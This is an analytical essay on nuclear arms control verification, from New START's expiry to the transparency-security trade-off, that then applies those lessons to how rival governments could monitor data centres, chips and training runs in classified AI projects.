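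That left New START as the only treaty under which Americans and Russians inspected each other's nuclear forces. In 2020 the two governments agreed to pause inspections because of the Covid-19 pandemic. They extended the treaty for five years in February 2021, but the inspections never restarted, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* notes. By 2022 Russia was fighting a full-scale war in Ukraine and refusing to readmit inspectors, and the United States declared it in breach of the treaty.

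In February 2023, President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending New START. Russia stopped providing data and attending meetings of the treaty's commission, though it promised to stay within the treaty's limits. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* records that Putin would resume only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine and Britain and France joined arms control talks. Neither condition concerned how inspections worked. The United States responded by withholding its own data and refusing Russian inspections, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

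The United States soon knew less about Russia's deployed warheads. In January 2025 the State Department reported that Russia had probably been close to the limit of 1,550 for much of 2024 and "may have exceeded" it by a small number at times. Russia was no longer giving inspectors a warhead count for each missile to check, and satellites could not show whether it was a few warheads over the limit.

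In September 2025 Russia offered to observe New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired, without verification. President Donald Trump said the proposal "sounds like a good idea to me", but according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* he apparently did not reply before the deadline. The two countries had already used the one extension the treaty allowed, and it expired on 5 February 2026. Apart from the 14 months between START and New START, this was the first time since July 1988 that neither country had a treaty right to inspect the other's nuclear missiles.

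Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, explain why unverified limits would have meant little. Without agreed definitions, each government could decide what counted as a deployed weapon. They cite the Oreshnik, a new Russian missile that they say Putin treats as intercontinental or intermediate-range as it suits him. Russia had reason to worry too. To meet the treaty's limits, the United States had disabled four of the 24 missile tubes on each of its submarines, a change that Jeffrey Lewis believed was fairly easy to reverse. Russian inspectors could no longer check whether the Navy had reopened the tubes or put more warheads on the missiles.

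### The position at the end of 2026

The day after New START expired, Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, said in Geneva that Trump wanted "a better agreement". According to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, DiNanno wanted it to cover all Russian nuclear weapons, including the short-range ones New START left out, and to address the growth of China's arsenal. Such an agreement would be much harder to verify. Short-range weapons are small, and negotiators had failed for fifty years to solve the problem of verifying stored warheads. China has also never admitted inspectors to its nuclear missile bases.

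Six months later there were no talks. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) ("How the American 'Better' Became the Enemy of the Good") reported in August that Washington had shown no interest in keeping the old limits and that Moscow saw no point in making new proposals. *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026) reported that by late September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, was saying that negotiations should have begun "yesterday".

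On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen for the first summit of the three countries' leaders. Their joint declaration repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". It also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. It gave no timetable and did not mention negotiations on limits, according to a Reuters report in The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin acknowledged that nobody would be forced to comply with it.

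China has long refused to discuss limits until the United States and Russia make deep cuts. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that Xi's statement before the meeting left this condition out, a possible sign of movement. But Trump told Fox News the same morning that the Chinese were asking for a cut of 2,000 American weapons, so they had probably not dropped the condition. The next day Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, said the summit might bring detailed discussion of arms control closer, but according to Kommersant, he saw no grounds for expecting formal talks, either with the United States alone or with China as well.

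## Why states accept or refuse monitoring

Moscow refused American inspectors for forty years, let them into its missile bases for most of the next three decades, and then refused to let them return. Coe and Vaynman explain such decisions by the transparency-security trade-off, in which access that proves compliance may also expose weaknesses a rival can exploit. A government that meant to comply could end its rival's fear of cheating by letting it inspect anywhere, but governments rarely offer this. Coe and Vaynman therefore think that fear of cheating alone does not explain why states avoid arms control.

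### The monitor and the armer

Coe and Vaynman imagine two states that divide something valuable, such as territory or influence, again in each period. One state, the armer, can try to build a new weapon. The other, the monitor, offers the armer a share and watches for signs of arming. The monitor can also choose conflict, which here includes war, sanctions and building its own weapons, since all of these protect its position but involve losses.

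Without a deal, the armer tries to build the weapon, because a stronger state can demand a larger share. The monitor expects this and may attack or start an arms race first. A deal would let both states avoid arming and fighting. The monitor would offer the armer a larger share as long as it did not arm, and would withdraw the offer if it caught the armer cheating.

In a closed deal, the monitor relies on its own spies and satellites. If they are too likely to miss cheating, the monitored state can offer an open deal, in which it admits inspectors, reports data or leaves some activities uncovered for satellites to see. This makes cheating easier to detect, but inspectors may also find targets, recruit agents or learn how well the state's other forces work. An open deal has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitor would rather attack than keep the deal.

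According to Coe and Vaynman, if inspectors learned nothing militarily useful, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. Suppose the armer could build a decisive weapon quickly and the monitor could respond only slowly. With perfect monitoring, the monitor would know at once that the armer had started and would respond at the same speed as it would have without a deal, so the deal would leave it no worse off.

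### The conditions in symbols

The values in this example are invented, and stand for what each state expects to gain over the whole future.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| δ | The worth of one unit next period, compared with one unit now | 0.95 |
| λ | The chance that one period of arming succeeds | 0.1 |
| k | The cost of one period of arming | 0.1 |
| M | The monitor's value from conflict | 15 |
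| B | The armer's value from conflict before it has the new weapon | 3 |
| N | The armer's value from conflict once it has the weapon | 8 or 18 |
| τ | The chance of detecting an attempt that has not yet succeeded | To be found |
| Mₒ | The monitor's value from conflict if the armer has admitted inspectors | To be found |

The two states divide one unit in every period, so the total available is 1/(1 − δ), or 20. Conflict leaves them with 15 + 3 = 18, so a deal can save a surplus, S, of 2.

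This assumes that the monitor would choose conflict without a deal, as it would in this example. If it tolerated the arming, the armer would spend an expected 0.69 before succeeding, leaving 19.31 to divide. Even if the weapon raised the armer's conflict value only to 8, the armer could expect at least 4.55 from continuing to arm. That would leave the monitor at most 14.76, so it does better by choosing conflict at once, which gives it 15.

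A closed deal is possible if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(N − B) − k

The right-hand side is the armer's gain from cheating for one period. It equals the chance of success times the value of the new weapon, discounted because the weapon comes a period later, minus the cost. The left-hand side is what the armer risks. The armer loses its reward if the arming succeeds, because the monitor then sees the weapon, or if the arming fails and the monitor detects the attempt.

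If the weapon raises the armer's value from 3 to 8, the gain from cheating is 0.95 × 0.1 × 5 − 0.1 = 0.375. The armer risks losing 1.9 × (0.1 + 0.9τ), where τ is the share of attempts that intelligence catches in each period. The risk equals the gain when τ is 0.108, so catching about 11 per cent of attempts would be enough to deter cheating. If the weapon raises the armer's value to 18, the gain is 1.325 and the monitor needs to catch about 66 per cent.

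Suppose the monitor's own intelligence can catch only 40 per cent. The armer then has to admit inspectors, and an open deal has to meet a further condition:

1 + δMₒ − k + δ[λN + (1 − λ)B] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

The armer can always expel the inspectors and start arming openly, which is worth −k + δ[λN + (1 − λ)B]. The monitor can wait a period and attack using what its inspectors have learned, which is worth δMₒ. The two states also share 1 in the current period. If these three amounts add up to more than 20, no division can keep both states in the deal.

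With N at 18, the condition becomes 5.175 + 0.95Mₒ ≤ 20, so Mₒ can be at most about 15.6. Inspections that improved the monitor's prospects in a conflict by just over 4 per cent would rule out a deal, even if they detected every violation. With N at 8, the limit on Mₒ is about 16.6.

Admitting inspectors can also raise the level of detection that the deal requires. If inspections make conflict more attractive to the monitor, the monitor has to keep more for itself and can offer the armer less. Suppose inspections raised the monitor's value for conflict to the limit of 15.6. If the armer's value stayed at 3, only certain detection would deter it from cheating. If the armer's value fell by as much as the monitor's rose, detection of about 70 per cent would be enough, because being caught would then hurt the armer more.

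The claim that a deal is always possible without the trade-off holds only if periods are short enough that little arming can succeed before the monitor reacts. If the monitor expected 16 from conflict instead of 15, the surplus would fall to 1, and even certain detection would not deter the armer when N is 18. So a weapon that a state could finish between inspections would be a problem even if inspectors learned no secrets.

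Both superpowers could arm, and each had to monitor the other. Coe and Vaynman extend the model to this case in their appendix and reach similar results, but the rewards for both sides now have to come from the same surplus. Two equal rivals might each expect 9 from conflict, or 14 after arming. Each gains 5 from the weapon, as in the easier example, but a closed deal now needs about 33 per cent detection on both sides instead of 11 per cent on one.

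### The 1964 freeze and SALT I

President Johnson's 1964 proposal would have frozen both sides' missiles, bombers and missile defences at existing levels. The United States sought extensive inspections but had not worked out what they would involve. The US State Department's *Summary of Actions* shows that in June 1964 senior officials still disagreed about what controls to put on launchers, how to limit research and prototype tests, and whether spot inspections also needed aerial surveillance. The Soviet Union rejected inspections, and Washington did not really want them either.

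Eight years later the two governments signed SALT I without inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to spy satellites, which in the model raised τ enough to make a closed deal possible. The negotiators had also switched from trying to limit missiles to limiting launchers, which satellites could detect.

This fits the theory well, but the balance of forces had changed too. A 1964 freeze would have left the Soviet Union well behind. According to a US Defense Department history, the Soviet Union had begun building up its missile force after backing down in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Moscow would probably have refused the freeze even if satellites could have verified it perfectly.

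SALT I also involved some openness. Coe and Vaynman count a state as cooperating when it carries out an activity without hiding it from the other side's intelligence, and Article V of the Interim Agreement banned deliberate concealment. Each side gave up some secrecy, but only about things the other's satellites could probably have found anyway.

### The two rounds of INF talks

In Coe and Vaynman's account, the first round of INF talks failed by 1983 because the United States wanted to inspect anywhere, which was too dangerous for both sides. Negotiators then found a safer way to inspect, both governments came to see the trade-off as mild, and they signed the treaty in 1987.

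The dates do not fit, because the American demand came in March 1987, late in the second round, and the source that Coe and Vaynman cite for an earlier demand is a newspaper article from that month. The Pentagon's 1983 study of Pershing bases suggests that the American side already saw the trade-off there as fairly mild when the first round collapsed.

There is better evidence that new technology made inspection safer. After the talks broke off, the defense secretary's office asked Sandia National Laboratories, which does engineering for American nuclear weapons, how inspectors might monitor the exits of a missile factory. By 1986 Sandia was working on specific designs, and it built a full-scale site to test them. A machine that can identify a banned missile without showing how a permitted one works makes violations easier to detect and reveals little else. But the 1990 dispute at Votkinsk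 shows that Soviet officials still had doubts about the X-ray machine more than two years after signing the treaty.

Coe and Vaynman cite historian Robert Service's account of an August 1986 Politburo meeting. The account fills part of the gap in the published notes. Oleg Grinevsky, the Soviet negotiator in Stockholm, argued that inspections would also let the Soviet Union learn about American forces. Marshal Akhromeyev objected that foreigners would see how weak and disorganised the Soviet divisions in Europe were, and "see all that shame". The political leaders outvoted him. That autumn, Gorbachev's advisers began preparing proposals for INF inspections.

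Before they accepted inspectors, the leaders had therefore considered what the inspectors might learn, as the theory requires. But the army had the same weaknesses as a year earlier, and only the leaders' concern about revealing them had changed.

### Measuring the trade-off before the outcome

If an analyst calls the trade-off "mild" just because the two sides reached a deal, and "severe" just because they did not, no outcome could disprove the theory. The analyst therefore has to judge how severe the trade-off was from evidence that existed before the negotiations ended.

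Coe and Vaynman suggest that small weapons need closer inspection if a state can make them quickly, at many sites, or in factories that also make permitted goods. They also suggest that inspection is more dangerous to a state when it keeps other secrets in the same place or is secretive in general. For example, reactors and enrichment plants are large, slow and few, but a state could turn their output into bombs at any of many military bases. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran followed this pattern by providing for close monitoring of nuclear plants, but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a weapon.

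Iraq is the best case for the theory because the evidence comes from the government that refused monitoring. After its defeat in 1991, Iraq gave up its banned weapons and had suspended the programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors. Drawing on work by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, Coe and Vaynman report that Iraq mostly obstructed them at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of his Special Security Office. That office had hidden the weapons programmes, so inspectors had reason to visit it, but it also protected Saddam.

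In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether accepting the inspectors' requests would endanger the regime. They had good reason to worry, because the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Senior officials in Washington took Saddam's obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons. In principle, a neutral body could protect a state's secrets by reporting only whether the state is complying, but the inspectors in Iraq worked for the United Nations, and that did not keep American intelligence out.

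The theory is less convincing where Coe and Vaynman classify similar evidence differently. In 1932 the British Admiralty opposed international inspection because it would reveal that stocks of war material had "dwindled to a dangerously low level". They call this a severe trade-off, and no deal was reached. Akhromeyev made much the same objection in 1986, but they call the Soviet trade-off mild, and a deal followed. They argue that the Soviet weaknesses threatened officials' careers more than the country's security. That may be true, but evidence that a division is disorganised can help an enemy as well as embarrass its general, and Akhromeyev was the officer best placed to judge the danger. Whether a deal was reached may have influenced how they classified each trade-off.

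The theory is better at explaining what the negotiators agreed to inspect. Washington kept inspections of missile bases, where it had less to lose than at suspected sites. The trade-off therefore eased partly because the negotiators asked to see less.

### Domestic politics and the standard of proof

*The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* (Gallagher, 1990) gives politics a larger role. In this account, governments agree on verification when influential people at home and abroad want a treaty and think that workable monitoring will not cost too much. Opponents try to block a treaty by making the already difficult task of designing inspections harder. They might, for instance, demand more certainty than any acceptable inspections could provide.

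Stronger verification would not have overcome all American opposition to a complete nuclear test ban. A larger quota of inspections would not have won over the Joint Chiefs of Staff in 1963, and the Reagan administration later announced that such a ban was not an American priority even if it could be verified.

Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic disputes over verification matter only because of the trade-off. Without it, each government could accept whatever monitoring the other's most suspicious faction demanded. This argument applies to sceptics who want proof that the other side is complying, but not to people who want the weapons for their own sake or expect to win an arms race. The model leaves such people out because it treats each state as a single actor that would rather avoid the costs of arming.

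*The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) adds that governments have often used arms control to gain an advantage over a rival by limiting the weapons in which the rival is stronger. A government with that aim could reject a fair treaty even if it welcomed good verification.

The standard of proof can also change with the politics of a treaty. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which campaigns for arms control, cited a Washington Post report that many Republican senators were judging New START by a markedly different standard than they had applied to President George W. Bush's Moscow Treaty. It also quoted Paula DeSutter, an assistant secretary of state, who had told Reuters that START's detailed lists and verification measures were no longer necessary. Some difference was reasonable, since New START's limits would last for years, but it is odd that New START faced harder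 questions about verification when it included inspections and the Moscow Treaty did not.

Gallagher also complained that the superpowers designed verification as a contest, which increased the pressure to cheat and spy. Gallagher wanted them to make more of the decisions together and to use verification for reassurance as well as deterrence. INF inspectors and their escorts did some of this when they measured sample missiles together and signed a common report.

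Sometimes governments do not get as far as designing inspections. Weisiger (2024) argues in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that they must first want a deal, and that even governments that want one may hide their eagerness because a rival who sees it will demand concessions on something else. This describes Russia's behaviour after 2023 better than the trade-off does, since Putin's conditions for returning to New START had nothing to do with what American inspectors might see.

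### Doubt about a rival as a reason to negotiate

Vaynman (2026), in *Enemies in Agreement*, argues that political upheaval in one country can make an arms control agreement more likely because its rivals become less sure how it will behave. A government that is certain its rival will cheat sees no point in negotiating. If a new leader takes power in the rival country, the possibility that he might be trustworthy is enough to change that calculation.

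Suppose a government gains 10 from a deal if its rival complies and loses 5 if the rival cheats. If it puts the chance of cheating at 90 per cent, it expects to lose 3.5. Inspections would reduce the loss from cheating to 2 but add a burden of 1 whether or not the rival cheats, so the government would still expect to lose 1.8. If a change of leader brings the chance of cheating down to 60 per cent, the government expects to gain 1 without inspections and 1.8 with them. It would then accept the deal with inspections, even though it still thinks its rival will probably cheat.

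Vaynman calls this "risking". Governments that already expect each other to comply respond to upheaval by "hedging", which means replacing an informal understanding with a written agreement and some light reporting.

The INF Treaty is Vaynman's main example of an agreement made amid such doubts. On 10 September 1987, Reagan's advisers ranked verification first among the unsettled issues and debated whether the new Soviet leaders were sincere about cooperating. Gorbachev's advisers had made a similar assessment of Reagan in December 1986, noting his falling popularity, the Iran–Contra scandal and his party's losses in the midterm elections.

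Upheaval explains the timing better than the trade-off alone, because a missile base held much the same secrets in 1987 as in 1983. But upheaval was not enough by itself, since the Soviet Union also changed leaders in 1982 and 1984, and the INF talks broke down between those two changes. Vaynman, who compiled a list of about 225 agreements since 1713 to study the question, claims only that upheaval makes agreements more likely on average, so one failure does not refute the argument.

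The two theories are compatible. Vaynman still treats the exposure of weaknesses as a drawback of monitoring, and doubt about a rival affects whether a government thinks it should accept that drawback.

### Weapons that resemble civilian goods

The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited large warships without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and looked nothing like a cargo ship, so spies and newspapers could keep track of construction. The same governments could not agree to limit air forces. A factory that made airliners could soon make bombers, so verifying a limit would have required inspectors, whom Britain and the United States did not want.

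Some political scientists who compare weapons look at two properties of the technology. The first is how easily an outsider can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, which affects how much monitoring a deal needs. This depends on the technology's size, how a state makes and deploys it, and how fast a civilian version can be converted to military use. The second is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, which affects how much inspectors might learn about things the deal doesn't cover.

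| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | ICBMs since about 1970 | Warships, combat aircraft |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Plants that make nuclear fuel or bomb material | Cyber weapons, drones, biotechnology, spacecraft since about 1970 |

The missile freeze failed when missiles and space rockets were still hard to tell apart. In 1962 American intelligence noted that the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force. By 1971 the ICBMs were in silos and the space rockets were larger and flew from well-known launch sites, so analysts could distinguish the two programmes. This made SALT I easier to verify, regardless of any improvement in the satellites.

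The same equipment can make reactor fuel or material for a bomb, so the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 needed inspectors to tell peaceful nuclear plants from military ones. But these plants are usually separate from other military activity, so an inspector inside one learns little about the country's army. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal secrets from their nuclear industry. They did not mention any danger to their armed forces, and they saw some benefit in letting Moscow confirm that they were not building a bomb.

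Arms control has the worst record with technologies that are widely used and whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. American and Soviet negotiators tried to ban anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, but a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. The Soviets repeatedly asked that the Space Shuttle count as a weapon, and the Americans refused. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could expose too much about American military and civilian space systems. Later talks also failed, even though the two governments agreed in the same years to inspect each other's missiles. A 1972 treaty bans biological weapons but does not provide for inspections.

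This classification leaves out some of what made the INF Treaty difficult. The SS-20 was easy to tell apart from civilian products, but it was small enough to hide, and inspectors at Votkinsk had to distinguish it from another missile that the treaty allowed.

AI software probably belongs with cyber weapons in the hardest group, because military and civilian versions can look alike and both armies and companies want it for many purposes.

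Better sensors could make some technologies easier to distinguish without inspectors. Coe and Vaynman suspect that satellites and electronic interception are one reason governments made more agreements in the later twentieth century. But better monitoring also helps states spy, because a photograph used to count missile silos can also be used to target them. Secrecy protects a state less as its rivals' sensors improve. The state then has less to lose by admitting inspectors, but it may also try harder to hide whatever the sensors have not found.

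Governments that cannot verify limits on a technology may still be able to limit its use. A ban on attacking satellites, for example, would not require inspecting spacecraft before launch, but other states would discover a violation only after the attack.

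## What a classified AI project shows from outside, and what inspectors would need to see

A rival watching a classified AI project (advanced AI development that a government runs or protects under national security secrecy) would probably start with its data centres. Satellites can see the huge buildings full of specialised chips needed to train the most advanced systems, while AI software may be hard to tell apart from civilian products.

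The chips are used mainly for training and inference. In training, thousands of them run together for weeks or months to set a model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. In inference, they run the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. Several proposed agreements limit training, so a rival would want to know how much computing power, or compute, a site has and what the site is using it for.

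### A data centre in Texas

No government publishes figures for a classified site, but a commercial one shows what outsiders can work out. OpenAI uses a data centre in Abilene, Texas, where Oracle owns the chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) that the computing equipment there could draw 824 megawatts by 1 November 2026. That is about the average electricity use of San Diego, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

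Epoch AI puts the site's compute at 1.019 million H100-equivalents, meaning it would take that many Nvidia H100 chips to match its performance. The site has fewer chips than that because its chips are newer and faster than the H100. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) lists 302,400 Nvidia B300 chips at Abilene, and the first two buildings probably hold about 50,000 older B200s each, for a total of about 400,000.

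Satellites supply much of the evidence. At one site, crews began clearing land in May 2024, and the first building was running by late September 2025. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so a building's cooling capacity indicates roughly how much power it can use. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that analysts count the cooling units and their fans, then estimate each unit's capacity from manufacturers' specifications. At a Google site in Omaha, analysts estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling from seven towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, almost exactly the figure in a permit. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they mistook one type of cooling for another and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for the building.

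About 80 per cent of Epoch AI's power estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Abilene, that range is about 590 to 1,150 megawatts. These figures are for capacity, and Epoch AI reports that data centres typically draw 60 to 80 per cent of capacity on average.

Some of the evidence came from people willing to talk. In September 2026 an Oracle executive said that the customer had received six of the eight buildings, with 618 megawatts. Epoch AI then assumed that the last two had opened by November, because the eighth building looked in March much as the third had seven months before it opened. A government running a secret project would not give investors progress reports, and it could keep its building permits out of public databases.

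Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is closer to what an intelligence analyst would face. In Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), analysts judged which buildings were running from the coloured smears that spinning fans leave in satellite images, water vapour above the cooling towers and cars parked outside. They estimated the site's power at 170 megawatts and its compute at 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is less than two-fifths of Abilene's compute per megawatt, so an analyst who knew only a site's power could badly misjudge how much computing it could do. On 6 November 2026 Epoch AI cut its compute estimate for another Huawei site, at Wuhu, from 97,000 H100-equivalents to 53,000 because it had changed its view of which chips were inside. Its power estimate barely changed.

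### Power records, chip sales and informants

Electricity records could help find a site that satellites had missed. A data centre draws a steady load day and night, while most commercial buildings use less at night. But Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady loads, and that some American crypto mines have capacities of up to 500 megawatts. Abilene has its own gas turbines, and a utility's records might miss power generated on site. A foreign government would need the utility's cooperation, or a spy, to see the records.

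Chip sales are easier to follow because so few companies make the parts. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced processors, and three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. They think much of the rest is traceable too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. That roughly limits how large a hidden site could be, but the limit is very high, since a million chips could fill a site on Abilene's scale. Sales records also identify the buyer without showing where the chips are or what they are used for.

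Informants can fill some of those gaps. A person familiar with the matter told Albergotti (2025), in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*, that one Amazon cluster was spread across Pennsylvania, Indiana and Mississippi and that most of its chips were doing inference. The Indiana site has no external cooling equipment to count, so Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) relied on regulatory filings, company statements and the time since each roof was finished.

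TechNode (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia and use them for inference, not training. This information also came from unnamed people. A rival most wants this kind of information and cannot get it from photographs, but it describes a plan that DeepSeek could change without altering the building.

Smaller sites are much harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably spot a data centre of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draws around 10 megawatts, because it has large cooling equipment on a fairly small building. A site with 1,000 has cooling units like those on a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. The 10-megawatt figure is based on a single study, in which an image classifier recognised every data centre above that size in its sample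 and missed every one below it.

Those estimates are for sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that a government might be able to conceal a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. One way might be to use a building like Amazon's standard design, which can hold tens of thousands of chips without obvious cooling equipment outside. In December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI compute. An intelligence agency would probably do better, because it has more satellites and sources that Epoch AI lacks.

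The United States is at least as exposed to this kind of observation as China. In June 2026 a Chinese satellite company under American sanctions published pictures of Nvidia's and Apple's headquarters in California and called them "routine satellite news" (Zhang 2026, *Chinese satellite company releases images of Nvidia, Apple HQs*).

### What stays out of sight

A photograph of Abilene cannot show whether its chips are training a model or answering customers' questions. Knowing what equipment is inside may not show this either. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, found documents indicating that Horinger has servers designed mainly for large-model training and inference, so those servers could be doing either.

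A site can also divide its chips among many jobs, and a forbidden job might need only a few of them. In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who want to halt the development of AI much smarter than humans, published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than developers had used for models near the state of the art that August. One per cent of Abilene's compute, working at half its peak speed, could perform that many operations in about 28 hours. The site's total electricity use would be unlikely to reveal such a run.

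Developers also keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with fewer operations. The draft treaty cites an estimate that the number needed falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a job that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 1,100 in two years and 370 in three, well below the size that satellites reliably detect. Some of the gains come in sudden jumps. The transformer design behind current language models saved about as much as two years of average progress. A rival watching the building would see no change when its owner made such a discovery.

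Spreading a project across many sites can also make it harder to detect. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could together carry out one large training run. Companies free to build what they like will usually prefer a few big sites, but a government breaking a treaty would have good reason to accept the inconvenience of many small ones.

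A government could also steal a model and skip the training. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The thief would still need chips to run the model, but not the huge cluster used to train it.

Outsiders know least about what a model can do. Soviet engineers had to test a missile in the open, where American radars and listening posts could follow it, but AI developers can test a model inside the building where they trained it. A rival that knew how much compute the developers used could roughly estimate the model's abilities, though efficiency gains it didn't know about would make the estimate too low.

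### From the building to the model

Inspectors could settle some of these questions, but each further step would expose more than the last.

| What inspectors confirm | What they would need | Secrets exposed |
|---|---|---|
| The site exists | Its coordinates and a visit | A target for attack or sabotage; plans for expansion |
| The number of chips | Access to the computer halls, serial numbers, cameras | Chip types, suppliers, total compute, how the chips are connected |
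| The kind of work | Measurements of power, heat and network traffic | When training runs start and end; surges in military or intelligence work |
| The training records | Logs, code and samples of data, and a way to rerun part of the work | Training methods, efficiency gains, classified data |
| The model itself | Permission to run tests on the real model | Its abilities and weaknesses, and the weights if security fails |

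The first two steps resemble the data exchanges under START. Scher and colleagues propose that governments declare every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, including its location, the types and serial numbers of its chips, and the connections between them. Governments would update the list every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Their draft also allows military strikes on AI hardware as a last resort, so a government that declared its clusters would be telling possible attackers where they were. Soviet planners had a similar worry about inspectors in the early 1960s.

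At a commercial site, measuring the kind of work the chips are doing is probably less intrusive than reading the records. But at a military site, a sudden rise in activity might alert inspectors to an operation, even if they never learned what the chips were calculating.

Training records are more sensitive because they could show a rival how to train a better model with its own chips. To check a record, inspectors could load a saved version of the partly trained model, repeat part of the training with the same code and data, and see whether the result matched the next saved version. This check requires the code and data, but the computer running it might keep both hidden from the inspectors.

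Testing the finished model raises two further problems. Inspectors have to know that they are testing the model the host uses, not a weaker one prepared for the visit. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the model in a protected part of a chip that accepts only code approved by both sides, but they doubt that existing chips could withstand a determined government. Even with the right model, inspectors might miss one of its abilities, since the science of testing models is young.

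The risk of theft also makes this step unlike anything in the INF Treaty. Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model, whereas an American inspector who measured an SS-25 at Votkinsk could not build one from the measurements.

### Silos, canisters and factory gates

Satellites can follow the construction of a data centre, as they could with a missile silo, because both are large, slow to build and fixed in place. Once built, though, a data centre is harder to judge from outside. A silo held one missile, but a data centre may hold no dangerous model or thousands of copies of one, and most data centres do lawful commercial work. Owners can also replace the chips without changing the building much, just as SALT I let both sides put missiles with more warheads into existing silos.

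A running workload is more like a missile in a sealed canister. The inspector knows that something is inside and has to identify it without seeing the secret parts, as INF inspectors did with neutron readings. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, argue that arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that independent experts can check against objective standards, and that AI has no comparable method for detecting harmful results before they happen. This is a fair point about what a model might do, but it applies less to the kind of work the chips are doing, which affects their power use and network traffic.

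A missile stayed the same while inspectors measured it, and the host country could not redesign it overnight to change its neutron emissions. Programmers, however, can rewrite an AI workload to imitate a permitted one, or stop it before inspectors arrive. Opening a missile canister also gave good evidence of what it had held the day before, but a chip may keep no trace of the previous day's work unless someone has recorded it.

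The data centre's network connection corresponds to the factory gate at Votkinsk, where inspectors could check what left the plant without going inside. With 2025 methods, training requires chips to exchange far more data than inference does, so a slow connection can keep a group of chips out of a larger training run. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow link to everything else. These chips could still send text answers to users, but could not usefully share the updates that training produces with chips outside the group. Inspectors could check the cables without reading any code.

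The limit might work well against a large run spread over many such groups, but it is much weaker against theft. A missile had a fixed size, but someone can split a file of weights into pieces, encrypt them and send them slowly among ordinary messages. Sending a terabyte at 10 megabits a second would take about nine days. Someone could also carry it out on a drive. More importantly, the Soviet Union had to move a missile out of the factory to deploy it, while a government can train a forbidden model and use it inside the same building. Scher and colleagues make the same comparison with the INF factory gates and conclude that monitoring the perimeter would provide only clues. They think reasonable assurance would also require some mix of cameras, inspectors and equipment inside.

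A chip factory may be the better counterpart of Votkinsk. Chips are physical objects with serial numbers and come from a small number of plants, so inspectors could follow them from the factory to a declared data centre, much as inspectors followed mobile missiles under START. As with the SS-20, though, inspectors at the gate can count only what leaves after they arrive. Millions of AI chips already exist, and some of their owners are unknown.

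### Combining outside observation with access

Scher and Thiergart set out to show how two governments could check each other's AI programmes, assuming that both badly wanted an agreement and that either might use the full resources of a state to cheat. They consider tracking chips more reliable than searching for secret data centres. Inspectors would visit declared sites, count the chips and install cameras to check that none were removed. These inspections could start at once, but most of the technical methods need years of research, so Scher and Thiergart suggest relying on physical access where the technology is not ready.

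"Compute accounting" is a proposed way to show that a site is not training a forbidden model. The operator keeps a log of what the chips do, and inspectors check parts of it by rerunning the work in a data centre that both sides trust. The operator then has to show that the hours left unchecked are too few to train such a model.

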